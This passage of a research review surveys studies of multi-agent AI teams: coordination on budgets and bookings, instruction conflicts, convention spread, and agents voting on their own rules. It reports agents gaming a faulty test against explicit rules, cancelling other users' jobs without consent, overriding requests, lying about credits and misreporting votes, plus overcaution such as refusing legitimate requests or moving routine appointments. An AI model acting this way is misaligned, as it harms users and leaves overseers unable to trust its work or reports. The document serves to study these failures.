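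Teams without messages reached only 7% of the optimum on the token budget with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. At the clinic, however, the Opus 5 team without messages did better than the one with them, with 81.0% against 69.5% on the runs that could be compared. The clinic's agents could all read and write shared patient notes, so they could pass on information even without messages. Adding messages didn't raise the success rate in CooperBench either.

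In one merge-queue scenario, an agent's rule file contained an instruction to merge the most valuable changes and let the least critical one slip, because not everything would fit before the deadline. Across the merge-queue scenarios, teams merged pairs of changes in order of value only 19–49% of the time, compared with about 50% for random order and 97–100% for coordinators. The teams improved when researchers told the agents the release manager's priorities, so part of the difficulty seems to have been that the agents didn't know how to rank the changes.

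### Why interference can raise the score

In the token-budget environment, any agent can cancel any job, including one that belongs to another agent's user. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

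One of the scenarios shows how that can happen. Four researchers have 92 jobs, which start automatically during the first 25 minutes:

| Researcher | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the researcher wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 | 72 million | Evidence for an executive review on Monday, as complete as possible |
| Viktor | 10 | 54 million | Priority for a paper, though the later runs add less |
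| Omar | 40 | 72 million | Routine checks; drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | 2 | 90 million | An experiment with no date yet; Friday is fine |

The jobs need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. Each of Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's jobs takes about 900 minutes, and Rosa's two take about 900 minutes together. If nobody intervenes, the jobs use 288 million ÷ 900 = 320,000 tokens a minute, and the budget runs out after about 312 minutes. By then, 90 of the 92 jobs are roughly a third done, and they add nothing to the score because only completed jobs count.

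Somebody has to cancel jobs early for the night to produce anything useful. Dropping Omar's and Rosa's jobs brings the total to 126 million tokens, and also dropping Viktor's last five runs brings it to 99 million. Nadia's jobs and the first half of Viktor's can then finish. This may not be the best plan by the researchers' scoring, but it fits the budget and takes account of what the users wrote.

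A coordinator has all four requests in its context and can work out how to resolve the conflict. In a team, the obvious solution is for Rosa's agent to cancel Rosa's jobs, but that agent may never act. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 (fewer than two of the sixteen, on average) and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

If Rosa's agent does nothing and Omar's agent cancels her jobs, the cancellation frees 90 million tokens, so more of the remaining work can finish. This raises the score, which has no penalty for failing to ask. The pattern may also arise because hardly any agent acted in the runs without interference.

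Interference isn't necessarily good for users. The agents were never told how many points each job was worth, so an agent that cancels someone else's job is guessing at its importance. Rosa probably wouldn't mind, since she offered to wait and asked only for a note, but Nadia would mind a great deal. According to the cluster's policy file, the tool can stop any job without checking ownership, and the log will record who did it. This describes what an agent is able to do, but the agent must decide whether it also counts as permission, just as it must decide whether adding an index changes the schema.

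The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because Paliskara and colleagues had Sonnet 5 judge whether the other agent had agreed or received notice, and they did not check its judgements against people's. Sonnet 5 also judged its own teams as well as its competitors'. Still, modest errors by the judge would not remove a difference as large as that between 0.59 and at least 3.9.

Opus 5's restraint had advantages, including a more even spread of results across the users than with Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. It was a drawback, however, when somebody's claim had to give way. At the clinic, teams running on Opus 5 often booked an urgent patient on a later day because they would not move a routine appointment. Such bookings accounted for 75% of the patients who missed their deadline when each patient explained everything in one call, and 57% when the facts arrived over several calls. Perhaps the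 caution that protected other people's jobs also made the agents too reluctant to move appointments, although the study did not test this.

### Requests that arrive too late

The personal assistants overrode each other even more often. Paliskara and colleagues count an agent's edit as an override when it goes against a user's explicit request and leaves that user worse off, for example by removing a dish the user had asked for. At least one override occurred in 72% of team runs with Opus 5, 74% with Sonnet 5, 65% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 77% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents still overrode each other even when an AGENTS.md file told them not to.

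Often the agent that placed the order had not yet seen the request. In 94–99% of the runs where a team placed an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request by another agent or by its own user. But when the order took effect, the request was in that agent's context in only 47–67% of cases. Orders respected the request 56–68% of the time when it was in context, compared with 19–36% when it was not.

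Late messages therefore explain some of the failures, but a third or more of the requests failed even when the agent could see them. These comparisons also can't show how much of the difference the message itself caused, since agents that read their messages before ordering may be more careful in other ways. The problem also occurred in nine scenarios with requests that affected safety, such as one from a user who needed to eat early because of a medication schedule.

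Agents also made claims about people that nothing in their context supported. Opus 5, acting as a judge, found at least one such claim in 58% of runs by Opus 5 teams and 53% of runs by Sonnet 5 teams. An unsupported claim about what a user would accept could make a conflict look resolved, and the user might not find out until the food arrived. The study does not establish that either the overrides or the unsupported claims caused the teams' lower scores.

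### Conflicts within one agent's context

A coordinator avoids many of these problems by bringing every request into one context. It then has to decide which request to follow, and models are not fully reliable at this either.

The simplest case is a conflict between an operator's system prompt and a user's message, because the system prompt should normally take priority. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small models inside agent teams. Each agent received four scores from 1 to 5, for pursuing its goal, staying in its role, keeping to what it was supposed to know and obeying explicit constraints. The average score fell when the system prompt and the user's request conflicted, even though the models' general ability was unchanged.

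To find where this happened, the researchers compared the models' attention on matched inputs with and without a conflict. Attention determines how much each part of the text affects the next word. The largest changes were in the middle layers, around layers 19–23 of Qwen2.5-7B and 18–22 of Llama 3.1-8B. Training only such layers to prefer answers that respected the system prompt raised one team's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical questions, by 5.6%. This is encouraging, but MedQA accuracy only indirectly measures whether an agent obeys the right instruction. The models were also far smaller than those in the migration experiment.

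Conflicts between users are harder, because there may be no standard order of priority. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the problem as choosing an action a to

maximise Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a), subject to a ∈ F

Here Uᵢ(a) is how well action a serves user i, wᵢ is the weight given to that user, and F is the set of permitted actions. F can exclude actions that satisfy a junior employee's request at the expense of a senior employee's conflicting one, or that reveal private information to someone with no right to it.

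The researchers tested 26 models. In one task, a chief executive might tell the agent to stop developing a new model and draft an announcement, while an engineer tells it to continue the work and post updates on a personal blog. The agent has to list the instructions it will accept. If A is the set it accepts and V is the set it should accept, its score is

F₁ = 2|A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|)

For example, an agent that accepts all four valid instructions and one invalid one scores 8/9, or about 89%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9%, so the strongest models can usually pick the right instructions when the order of authority is clear. Newer models are not always better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5%, but GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 74.4%.

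The agent then has to carry out the instructions it has accepted. The researchers gave these simple conditions that a program could check, such as a limit of 100 words. Conflict reduced accuracy for nearly every model, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Accuracy when requests agree | Accuracy when requests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
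| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

This test had only one turn, so the agents could not forget anything over a long conversation. In a separate test with several turns, the agent had to protect private information while some users tried to persuade it to break its rules. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed anything it shouldn't, scoring 99.9%, but it scored only 60.4% for helping users who had permission. A model can appear very good at enforcing a rule because it also refuses many legitimate requests.

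Agents also had trouble finding out what users wanted. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in only 80.1% of cases when it had to schedule a meeting. Its success rate was 85.2% when participants gave their full availability at once and 75.0% when they revealed only part of it. Some weaker models announced an agreement without asking for the missing information.

The interfaces had no separate role for each user, so the researchers put everyone's requests into a single user message, with a name attached to each. This may have made the task harder, because the models had to work out from the text alone who had authority.

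In another respect, the tests were easier than real conflicts, because the researchers had already decided whose request should win. Yang and colleagues warn against using seniority to settle conflicts in practice. They recommend explicit policies based on ownership, delegation and consent, with a way for users to challenge a decision. In the migration experiment, nobody had told the agents which of the three users had priority, so even a model with a perfect score on the selection task would have had no basis for choosing Rust over Go.

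## How unwritten conventions spread and displace the stated rule

Agents can also drift from a rule that every user wants them to keep. They copy how other agents do the work, and after a while the team follows a convention that nobody wrote down. Most research on how conventions form uses a simple game with no written rule to break.

### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 agents play the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same name. It works as follows:

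1. A program draws two agents at random.
2. Each agent picks a name from a list of ten letters, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent remembers both choices and the result, for its last five interactions only. The program then draws another pair.

The prompt describes a game between two players. It never mentions a group, and the agents earn nothing extra if the whole group agrees.

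Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 70B responds to each short history in a simpler version with only two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, it picks M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from half. It repeats the winning letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switches letters 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

Suppose there are four agents. In round 1, agents 1 and 2 choose different letters, while agents 3 and 4 both choose M. In round 2, agent 1 meets agent 3 and agent 2 meets agent 4. If they all behave as the model usually does, their memories will look like this:

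| Agent | Round 1: own choice, partner's choice | Round 2: own choice, partner's choice | Chance of choosing M in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q, M | M, M | 100% |
| 2 | M, Q | Q, M | 84.8% |
| 3 | M, M | M, M | 99.9% |
| 4 | M, M | M, Q | 15.9% |

Three of the four agents will now probably choose M, mainly because agents 3 and 4 happened to match on it at the start. In the full game with ten letters, groups running on three of the four models had settled on a single letter by round 15. Groups running on Llama 2, the weakest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

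Agent 2's history shows how a group can favour a letter that its members do not prefer. An agent with the mirror-image history (Q, M and then M, Q) chooses Q only 45.1% of the time, but would choose it 84.8% of the time if the model treated the letters alike. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents choose M 56.3% of the time in their third interaction. After that they meet M more often in successful rounds, which makes them choose it even more often. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, and testing one agent with an empty memory would not reveal it.

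### How a few agents can change a convention

Once a group had a convention, the agents kept to it. Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly they did so by adding agents that always chose the other letter, whatever their partners did. If there were enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched to their letter.

The share of committed agents needed varied widely. In one case with Llama 3 70B, 2% of the population was enough, or one agent in a group of 48. In another, with Llama 2 70B, it took 67%. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B gave up their weaker letter with no committed agents. An experiment with people found a threshold of 25%.

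The threshold for overturning a convention, meaning how many committed agents it takes, varies partly because it depends on which convention is replacing which, so a group has no single threshold. It takes more agents to overturn a letter that the group tends to favour than to overturn its rival. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that a small committed group can sometimes get round a high threshold by first moving the population to an intermediate convention, but such shortcuts were rare.

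Committed agents' influence also depends on their connections. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated groups in which each agent interacted only with its neighbours in a network. In the most uneven network, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents had the most connections, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they had the fewest. In a coding team, the well-connected agent might be the one whose code the other agents use as a template.

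### How group size changes the result

To study much larger groups, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the live models with a table of their choices. With two words to choose from, each interaction leaves one of four possible records in an agent's memory. A memory of up to five interactions can therefore be in

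1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

states. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing either word in every state, then ran the game from those probabilities.

For one pair of words with GPT-4o, the favoured word won 59.9% of the time in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100 and always in groups of 1,000. A few chance matches at the start can settle the outcome in a small group, but in a large group they average out, and a slight asymmetry in how the model responds to its memories decides the result.

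A larger group can even reverse a model's preference. Llama 3.1 on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A trial with three agents may therefore be a poor guide to what a hundred will do. These simulations used four models from 2024 and early 2025, and outcomes differed considerably between them, so the exact numbers will not apply to current agents.

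### A convention that breaks a written rule

All the names in the naming game are equally good, so a group does no harm by switching from one to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a convention that the agents' instructions forbade. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and analysis of each in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited changing the tests, bypassing them, or writing code that treated particular test inputs as special cases. If an agent could not complete the task as specified, it was supposed to write ABORT and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

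In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. It therefore marked cheats "accepted" and honest solutions "rejected."

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents cheated once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work. This contrast may exaggerate the effect, because a team with a clean record may have had a problem that was harder to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid decided how many cheats each agent would see:

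| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

The effect is still very large. The cheating also started without a dishonest teammate, since 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that sentence. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty record and without that sentence.

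The written rule was in every agent's instructions throughout. The agents that saw a cheat also saw how a teammate had done the work and that the system had accepted it, and most of them followed that example. A convention displaces a rule this way without anyone editing the rule or arguing against it. Suppose the pre-merge check tests only whether a date is valid. The reports agent's dates in Sydney time will pass, and the next agent will find a rule that requires UTC alongside a lot of accepted work that uses Sydney time.

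The habit of cheating depended on the agent's context. When agents started a new problem with an empty record but stayed in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%.

### How far the cheating spread

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see its six neighbours' code from the previous round. There were no labels this time. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

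Some of this cheating may have begun without the planted agent. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread was not inevitable.

The results also depend heavily on the model. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That may not hold for every Claude model or every setting. According to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In that study, the first cheater had learned to cheat in training, and its cheats reached other agents through code, saved memories and plans.

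### Why rejecting the cheat helped little

Vaid expected agents to copy a cheat because it had been approved. Approval did matter, but 68% of agents still copied the cheat when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, down from 96% without that line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated anyway.

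*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes between two reasons an agent may conform. It may want to gain acceptance and avoid conflict, or it may treat the others' answers as information. A "rejected" label shows the agent that the group disapproves, which should weaken the first motive. But the rejected code is still in the record, so the agent can still learn from it how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. The agent can also run the visible tests to confirm that the trick works.

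Another of Vaid's comparisons supports this reading. When the cheat appeared in the record without a label, 74 of 84 agents copied it, almost as many as the 81 of 84 who copied it when it was marked as accepted. Telling agents that a peer broke a rule, without showing them how, seems to have a weaker effect. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave purchasing agents a written environmental rule and told some of them that a peer had escaped an audit. This significantly reduced compliance in only two of the twelve models, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. An obvious next step is to test deleting rejected cheats from the record, which Vaid suggests but has not yet tried.

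Warnings from other agents worked better, provided they came early. When the cheat had no label, one chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the cheat had been marked as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even though the warning was still correct and they could still read it.

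### When a lone objection is correct

A group can also choose wrongly because one member's knowledge never affects the decision. Anthropic tested this with a hidden-profile task, in which the facts every member has favor the wrong choice, while those favoring the right one are scattered among the members.

For example, four agents have to choose between two job candidates. They all know three strengths of the first candidate and one strength of the second. Each agent also knows one more strength of the second candidate that the others don't. Every agent therefore counts three strengths for the first candidate and two for the second. If they pooled their facts, they would count three for the first and five for the second.

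Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model with groups of four agents, on decisions such as hiring, investing and buying property. The agents discussed the options and then voted, and a group succeeded if a majority chose the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models succeeded 17–36% of the time, less than the 50% expected if each group had decided by a single coin toss. Single agents given all the facts scored close to 100%.

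In human groups, people either never mention what only they know or don't press the point once the others seem to agree. Anthropic sees the same pattern in its agents. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) examined the second failure by giving agents a private opinion that differed from the one the group seemed to hold. Many went along with the group in public, even when the prompt didn't tell them that the others agreed or ask them to fit in. In fact, 80% of the group privately objected. When asked in private, the agents underestimated this share by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model.

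Silence is therefore poor evidence of agreement about a shared rule. All three agents in the repository might have noticed that the invoices break the UTC rule, and each might have taken the others' silence as a sign that Sydney time was fine. One objection can help a good deal. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites work in which a peer that broke a unanimous vote made other agents less likely to conform, even though its own answer was also wrong.

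However, making agents defer to every lone dissenter would be risky. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied often, agents running on Sonnet models chose correctly only 62% of the time, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent that believes dissenters more readily will do better on the hidden-profile task but worse with the lying scout, unless it can also judge which dissenters to believe.

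### Influence or identical copies

A serious objection to calling any of this a convention is that agents running on the same model may act alike simply because they are copies, without influencing each other.

Anthropic's own examples show how strongly agents can converge on the same choice independently. In one, 30 agents came online at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where Anthropic suggested no subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in separate runs cannot have copied each other. By the definition used here, the shared branch name was not a convention, because the agents did not choose it on account of the others, though someone who saw only the branch names might well conclude that it was.

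Removing a bad example from the record should change what agents do only if they follow each other. If they are merely alike, the owner has to change the instructions or the model.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to keep the model and the task fixed and vary only what the agents see of each other. Vaid did this by varying the number of cheats in the record. With gpt-5.6-luna, 44% of agents cheated when they saw no accepted cheat, about the same rate as copies of that model by themselves under those instructions. When they saw one teammate's cheat, 96% cheated. Both explanations are therefore partly right, and influence accounts for a little over half of the cheating.

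De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, separated the two causes with a formula. They showed an agent a list of the others' opinions and asked which of two opinions, A or B, it supported. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports B to +1 if everyone supports A. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the agent's probability of choosing A was close to

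P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A. For copies that ignored each other, P would be the same whatever the value of m.

Take an agent with β = 2 and h = 0.2. If the group is evenly split, m is 0 and the agent chooses A 69% of the time. If 90% of the group supports B, m is −0.8 and the agent chooses A only 8% of the time. A large majority for B can then sustain itself, although every agent leans towards A. For β above 1, this can happen when

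|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, so a leaning of 0.2 is too weak to undo a large majority for B. The tipping point is about 72% for B. If the group starts well above that, it will settle at about 94% for B and stay there for a long time. If it starts well below, it will drift back to A.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within this limit for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. On one question about gender, groups of 50 Gemma agents always moved to one opinion if they started evenly split, and almost always to the opposite opinion if 90% of them started with it. This could not have happened if the agents had ignored each other. But they had only each other's opinions to go on, so they may have followed the majority more readily than they would in a task where they could check the facts.

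Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise a different criticism of the naming game in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, arguing that the models may be reproducing published research on such games. When they showed the prompt to a range of models, most identified a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked said it was playing against a single partner. If agents had always kept the first name that worked, different pairs would have stuck to different names and the group would never have agreed. Memorising the outcome also would not explain why committed minorities can overturn a convention.

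The reply is convincing about the group's behaviour but less so about individual moves, since a model could easily have learned from its training data to repeat whatever worked. Where the habit came from hardly matters to the owner of a rule file, because it can displace a rule either way.

Contact alone does not seem to produce conventions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that direct interactions did not make the agents more alike. The agents had varied instructions and, unlike naming-game players, probably had little to gain from matching each other. By contrast, three coding agents in one repository have to pass the same tests, and each can see which of the others' changes passed.

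## Agents that propose, vote on and amend their own rules

A convention can displace a written rule without anyone deciding that it should. Agents can also change their rules on purpose, through a set procedure such as a vote. That procedure is itself a rule, and the agents may be able to change it too.

### A game made of rule changes

In 1982, the philosopher Peter Suber published Nomic, a game in which players take turns proposing to add, amend or repeal the game's own rules, and everybody votes on each proposal. At first, a proposal passes only if the vote is unanimous. After two rounds of turns, a majority is enough, unless the players have changed the voting requirement by then.

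Suber divided the starting rules into mutable ones, which players can amend by an ordinary vote, and immutable ones, which they must first make mutable by a unanimous vote. The extra step matters because a rule is only as secure as the easiest way to change it. Suppose the three agents in the repository require a unanimous vote to change the UTC rule, but can amend that requirement by majority. Two agents who want Sydney time can repeal the requirement and then change the UTC rule, winning both votes two to one. To prevent this, changing or repealing the requirement must also take a unanimous vote.

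A majority can even abolish voting. If two of the agents vote to give the release agent sole power over the rules, they can't vote to take it back.

### Self-votes and alliances in NomicLaw

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *NomicLaw*, turned part of this idea into an experiment with ten open-weight models. They gave groups of agents a legal dilemma about AI regulation to settle over five rounds. Each round went as follows:

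1. Every agent proposes a rule and argues for it.
2. Every agent votes for exactly one proposal, which can be its own.
3. The agent whose rule wins gets 10 points. If no rule wins, the agents get 5 points each.

Despite the name, the agents could not change how they voted, and the winning rules never took effect. Agents also earned points for getting their own rules adopted, whether or not the rules were any good.

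Agents in groups where every agent ran on the same model often voted for themselves. Llama 2 agents did so 87% of the time and Qwen3 agents 74%. In mixed groups, where every agent ran on a different model, no model voted for itself more than 44% of the time, and most did so 15% to 33% of the time. Agents in single-model groups were also more likely to return a vote to an agent that had supported them in the previous round (45% versus 16%).

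Hota and Jokinen attribute these differences to the mix of models, but the single-model groups had five agents and the mixed groups had ten. An agent voting at random would pick any given proposal 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% of the time in a group of ten. Agents returned votes 2.3 times as often as expected by chance in single-model groups and 1.6 times as often in mixed groups, a much smaller gap than in the raw rates. Their measure of how densely votes link the agents appears to reflect only group size. One vote each gives 5 of 20 possible links among five agents and 10 of 90 among ten, which match the reported 0.25 and 0.11.

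Alliances were unstable in both kinds of group. Agents joined or left the winning side between rounds 36% of the time in single-model groups and 39% in mixed ones. The mixed groups failed to choose a winner in 30 of 120 rounds.

### Five towns with one constitution

Votes had real effects in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a simulation built by the company Emergence AI. Ten agents lived for 15 days in a town with more than 40 locations. Each had a role, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist, and an energy level that fell constantly. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by convincing the others that their work deserved a grant. An agent died if its energy reached zero or if the others voted to remove it.

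The town started with a constitution of five articles. Agents could amend it if 70% of them approved, counting the proposer, so a proposal in a town of ten needed six other votes. An administrator agent then carried out the result. The 70% threshold was part of the constitution, so in principle the agents could have changed it, as players can change the voting rules in the game Nomic.

Akkil and colleagues ran five versions of the town that differed only in the models behind the agents. In every version, the prompts and tool descriptions prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for committing them.

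| World | Proposals and votes | Articles added | Agents alive after 15 days | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 10 | 5.3% of actions |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Few proposals, mostly approved | 0 | 0 | 4.6% of actions |
| GPT-5-mini | Some proposals, no votes | 0 | 0 | 0.4% of actions |
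| Mixed | Most votes of any world, about 55% in favour | 15 | 3 | 237 in total |

The Grok and GPT-5-mini agents had the same constitution and voting procedure, and neither group survived. The Grok agents began punching and robbing each other within hours, and all ten were dead within a week. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but also died. They never voted to remove anyone, so they must have run out of energy.

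The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that research claims be testable. Akkil and colleagues class an approval rate of 98% as rubber-stamping, but the rate may overstate how much the agents agreed. A proposal passed automatically once it had six votes besides the proposer's, and the 332 votes average 5.7 per proposal, so agents who objected may often have been too late to vote. The prompt also gave agents a reason to make proposals, because an accepted proposal restored their "influence", one of the needs they had to maintain.

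Nobody measured whether the agents obeyed their 32 new articles. Oddly, the emphasis on testable claims led some agents to spread claims they knew to be false, as declared experiments on how the others would react. The Claude world also had the most confirmed lies outside such experiments. In 18 messages, agents asked for credits, claiming to have none, when the town's ledger showed that they did.

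Agents also misreported the law. In the mixed world, one announced that Article 15 was active when the town had rejected it. Thirty-seven hours after another proposal was rejected, an agent that had voted on it said it had passed. The administrator marked a plan to create a new agent called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents still enacted a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux. A formal vote establishes a group's rules, but agents that don't check the record can still act on a mistaken version of them.

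### The same models in mixed company

The mixed world had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Recorded violations made up 0.4% of Grok's actions there, compared with 4.6% in its own world. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, and GPT-5-mini's barely changed.

The Claude agents committed no violations in their own world and three in the mixed one, out of 8,168 actions. An agent called Kade committed all three. Kade threatened a Gemini agent called Flora once and stole from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Akkil and colleagues call such changes normative drift, because an agent's behaviour seems to depend partly on the norms of the agents around it.

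That is plausible, and Vaid's experiments with cheating support it, but these percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations in the mixed world, while the third committed only three, so running on Gemini was not enough to make an agent violent. Each model also filled all ten roles in its own world but only two or three in the mixed world, so some of Grok's improvement could have come from the roles its agents had.

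Amending the constitution probably became harder as agents died. If the town counted only living agents, the last three all had to agree, because two votes out of three (67%) would not have been enough to pass an amendment.

Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and saw the same broad pattern, but they report numbers from only one run of each. Emergence AI also built the platform and chose the measures. The models were cheap, and newer versions have since overtaken them. The researchers warn against using the results to rank models. The experiment shows that very different outcomes are possible under the same constitution, but not how well current models would govern themselves.

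### A constitution that grew fifty-fold

The 32 new articles in the Claude world suggest that agents find it easy to add rules. Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, describes a more extreme case in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, written with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew. Hall gave a group of Claude agents different goals and personalities and had them divide a fixed pool of tokens in each session. Together, the agents wanted more tokens than the pool held, so they had to compromise. They could propose, debate, amend and vote on policies, and Hall encouraged them to write a constitution as they went.

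Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000. By the end, the agents were spending almost all their time in full session on procedural amendments and very little on the tokens. They also openly worried that they could no longer keep track of the weaknesses in their procedures. Kozobarich, who also discusses the experiment, quotes the agents' warning about becoming "bogged down in process at the expense of action", but they kept adding procedure.

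Hall's account is brief and has no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the growth came from his encouragement. But such growth could happen without anyone wanting it. An agent that notices a gap can propose a clause to close it, and the others have little reason to object if the clause is sensible. Each new clause can conflict with existing ones, which creates more gaps. No vote is about whether the whole text has become too long. In the AI Village, Kozobarich saw a plan for a scavenger hunt grow in the same way within five minutes, as agents added sensor data, a dashboard and a schedule covering 24 time zones.

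A long constitution also takes up room in every agent's context, so agents are more likely to work from a summary of it.

Hall and his co-authors also ran a legislature in class, in which agents represented about thirty students. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy votes on three shareholder proposals, and the software enforced the deals. Many agents spent tokens on others who were already going to vote their way. One voted against every preference of the student it represented. In an earlier test, the agents predicted their students' votes correctly only 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A vote among such agents could follow the procedure and still not reflect what their users want. The researchers suspect that the agents didn't bargain seriously because the tokens carried too little at stake.

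### A fishery governed by programs

Survival was at stake in a fishery that Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used to test self-government. Rehm, who works at Meta, had five agents share a lake for up to twelve rounds. If S is the stock of fish in one round, the stock in the next is

S′ = min(C, 2 × (S − total catch))

Whatever the agents leave in the lake doubles, up to the lake's capacity C. Each agent needs 7 units a round, so the group needs 35. An agent that falls short uses its savings, and when its savings run out, it starves and leaves the game.

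At a capacity of 100, the agents can catch 50 units every round without shrinking the stock, which is more than they need. In the harshest version of the game, the capacity falls to 56, so they can sustainably catch only 28 units, exactly enough for four of them.

The agents discussed the situation each round and wrote laws as short Python programs. A law could limit catches, impose penalties, share out a common treasury or expel a member. The software tested each law on a copy of the game and showed voters a summary of its effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round. A catch limit written as code means the same thing to every agent, so these laws avoided the problem of interpretation that rule files have.

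Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each, so each success rate comes from 40 runs. A run succeeded if it lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved. Letting agents make laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75.0% when fish were plentiful, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, laws raised it only from 0% to 2.5%, or one run in 40.

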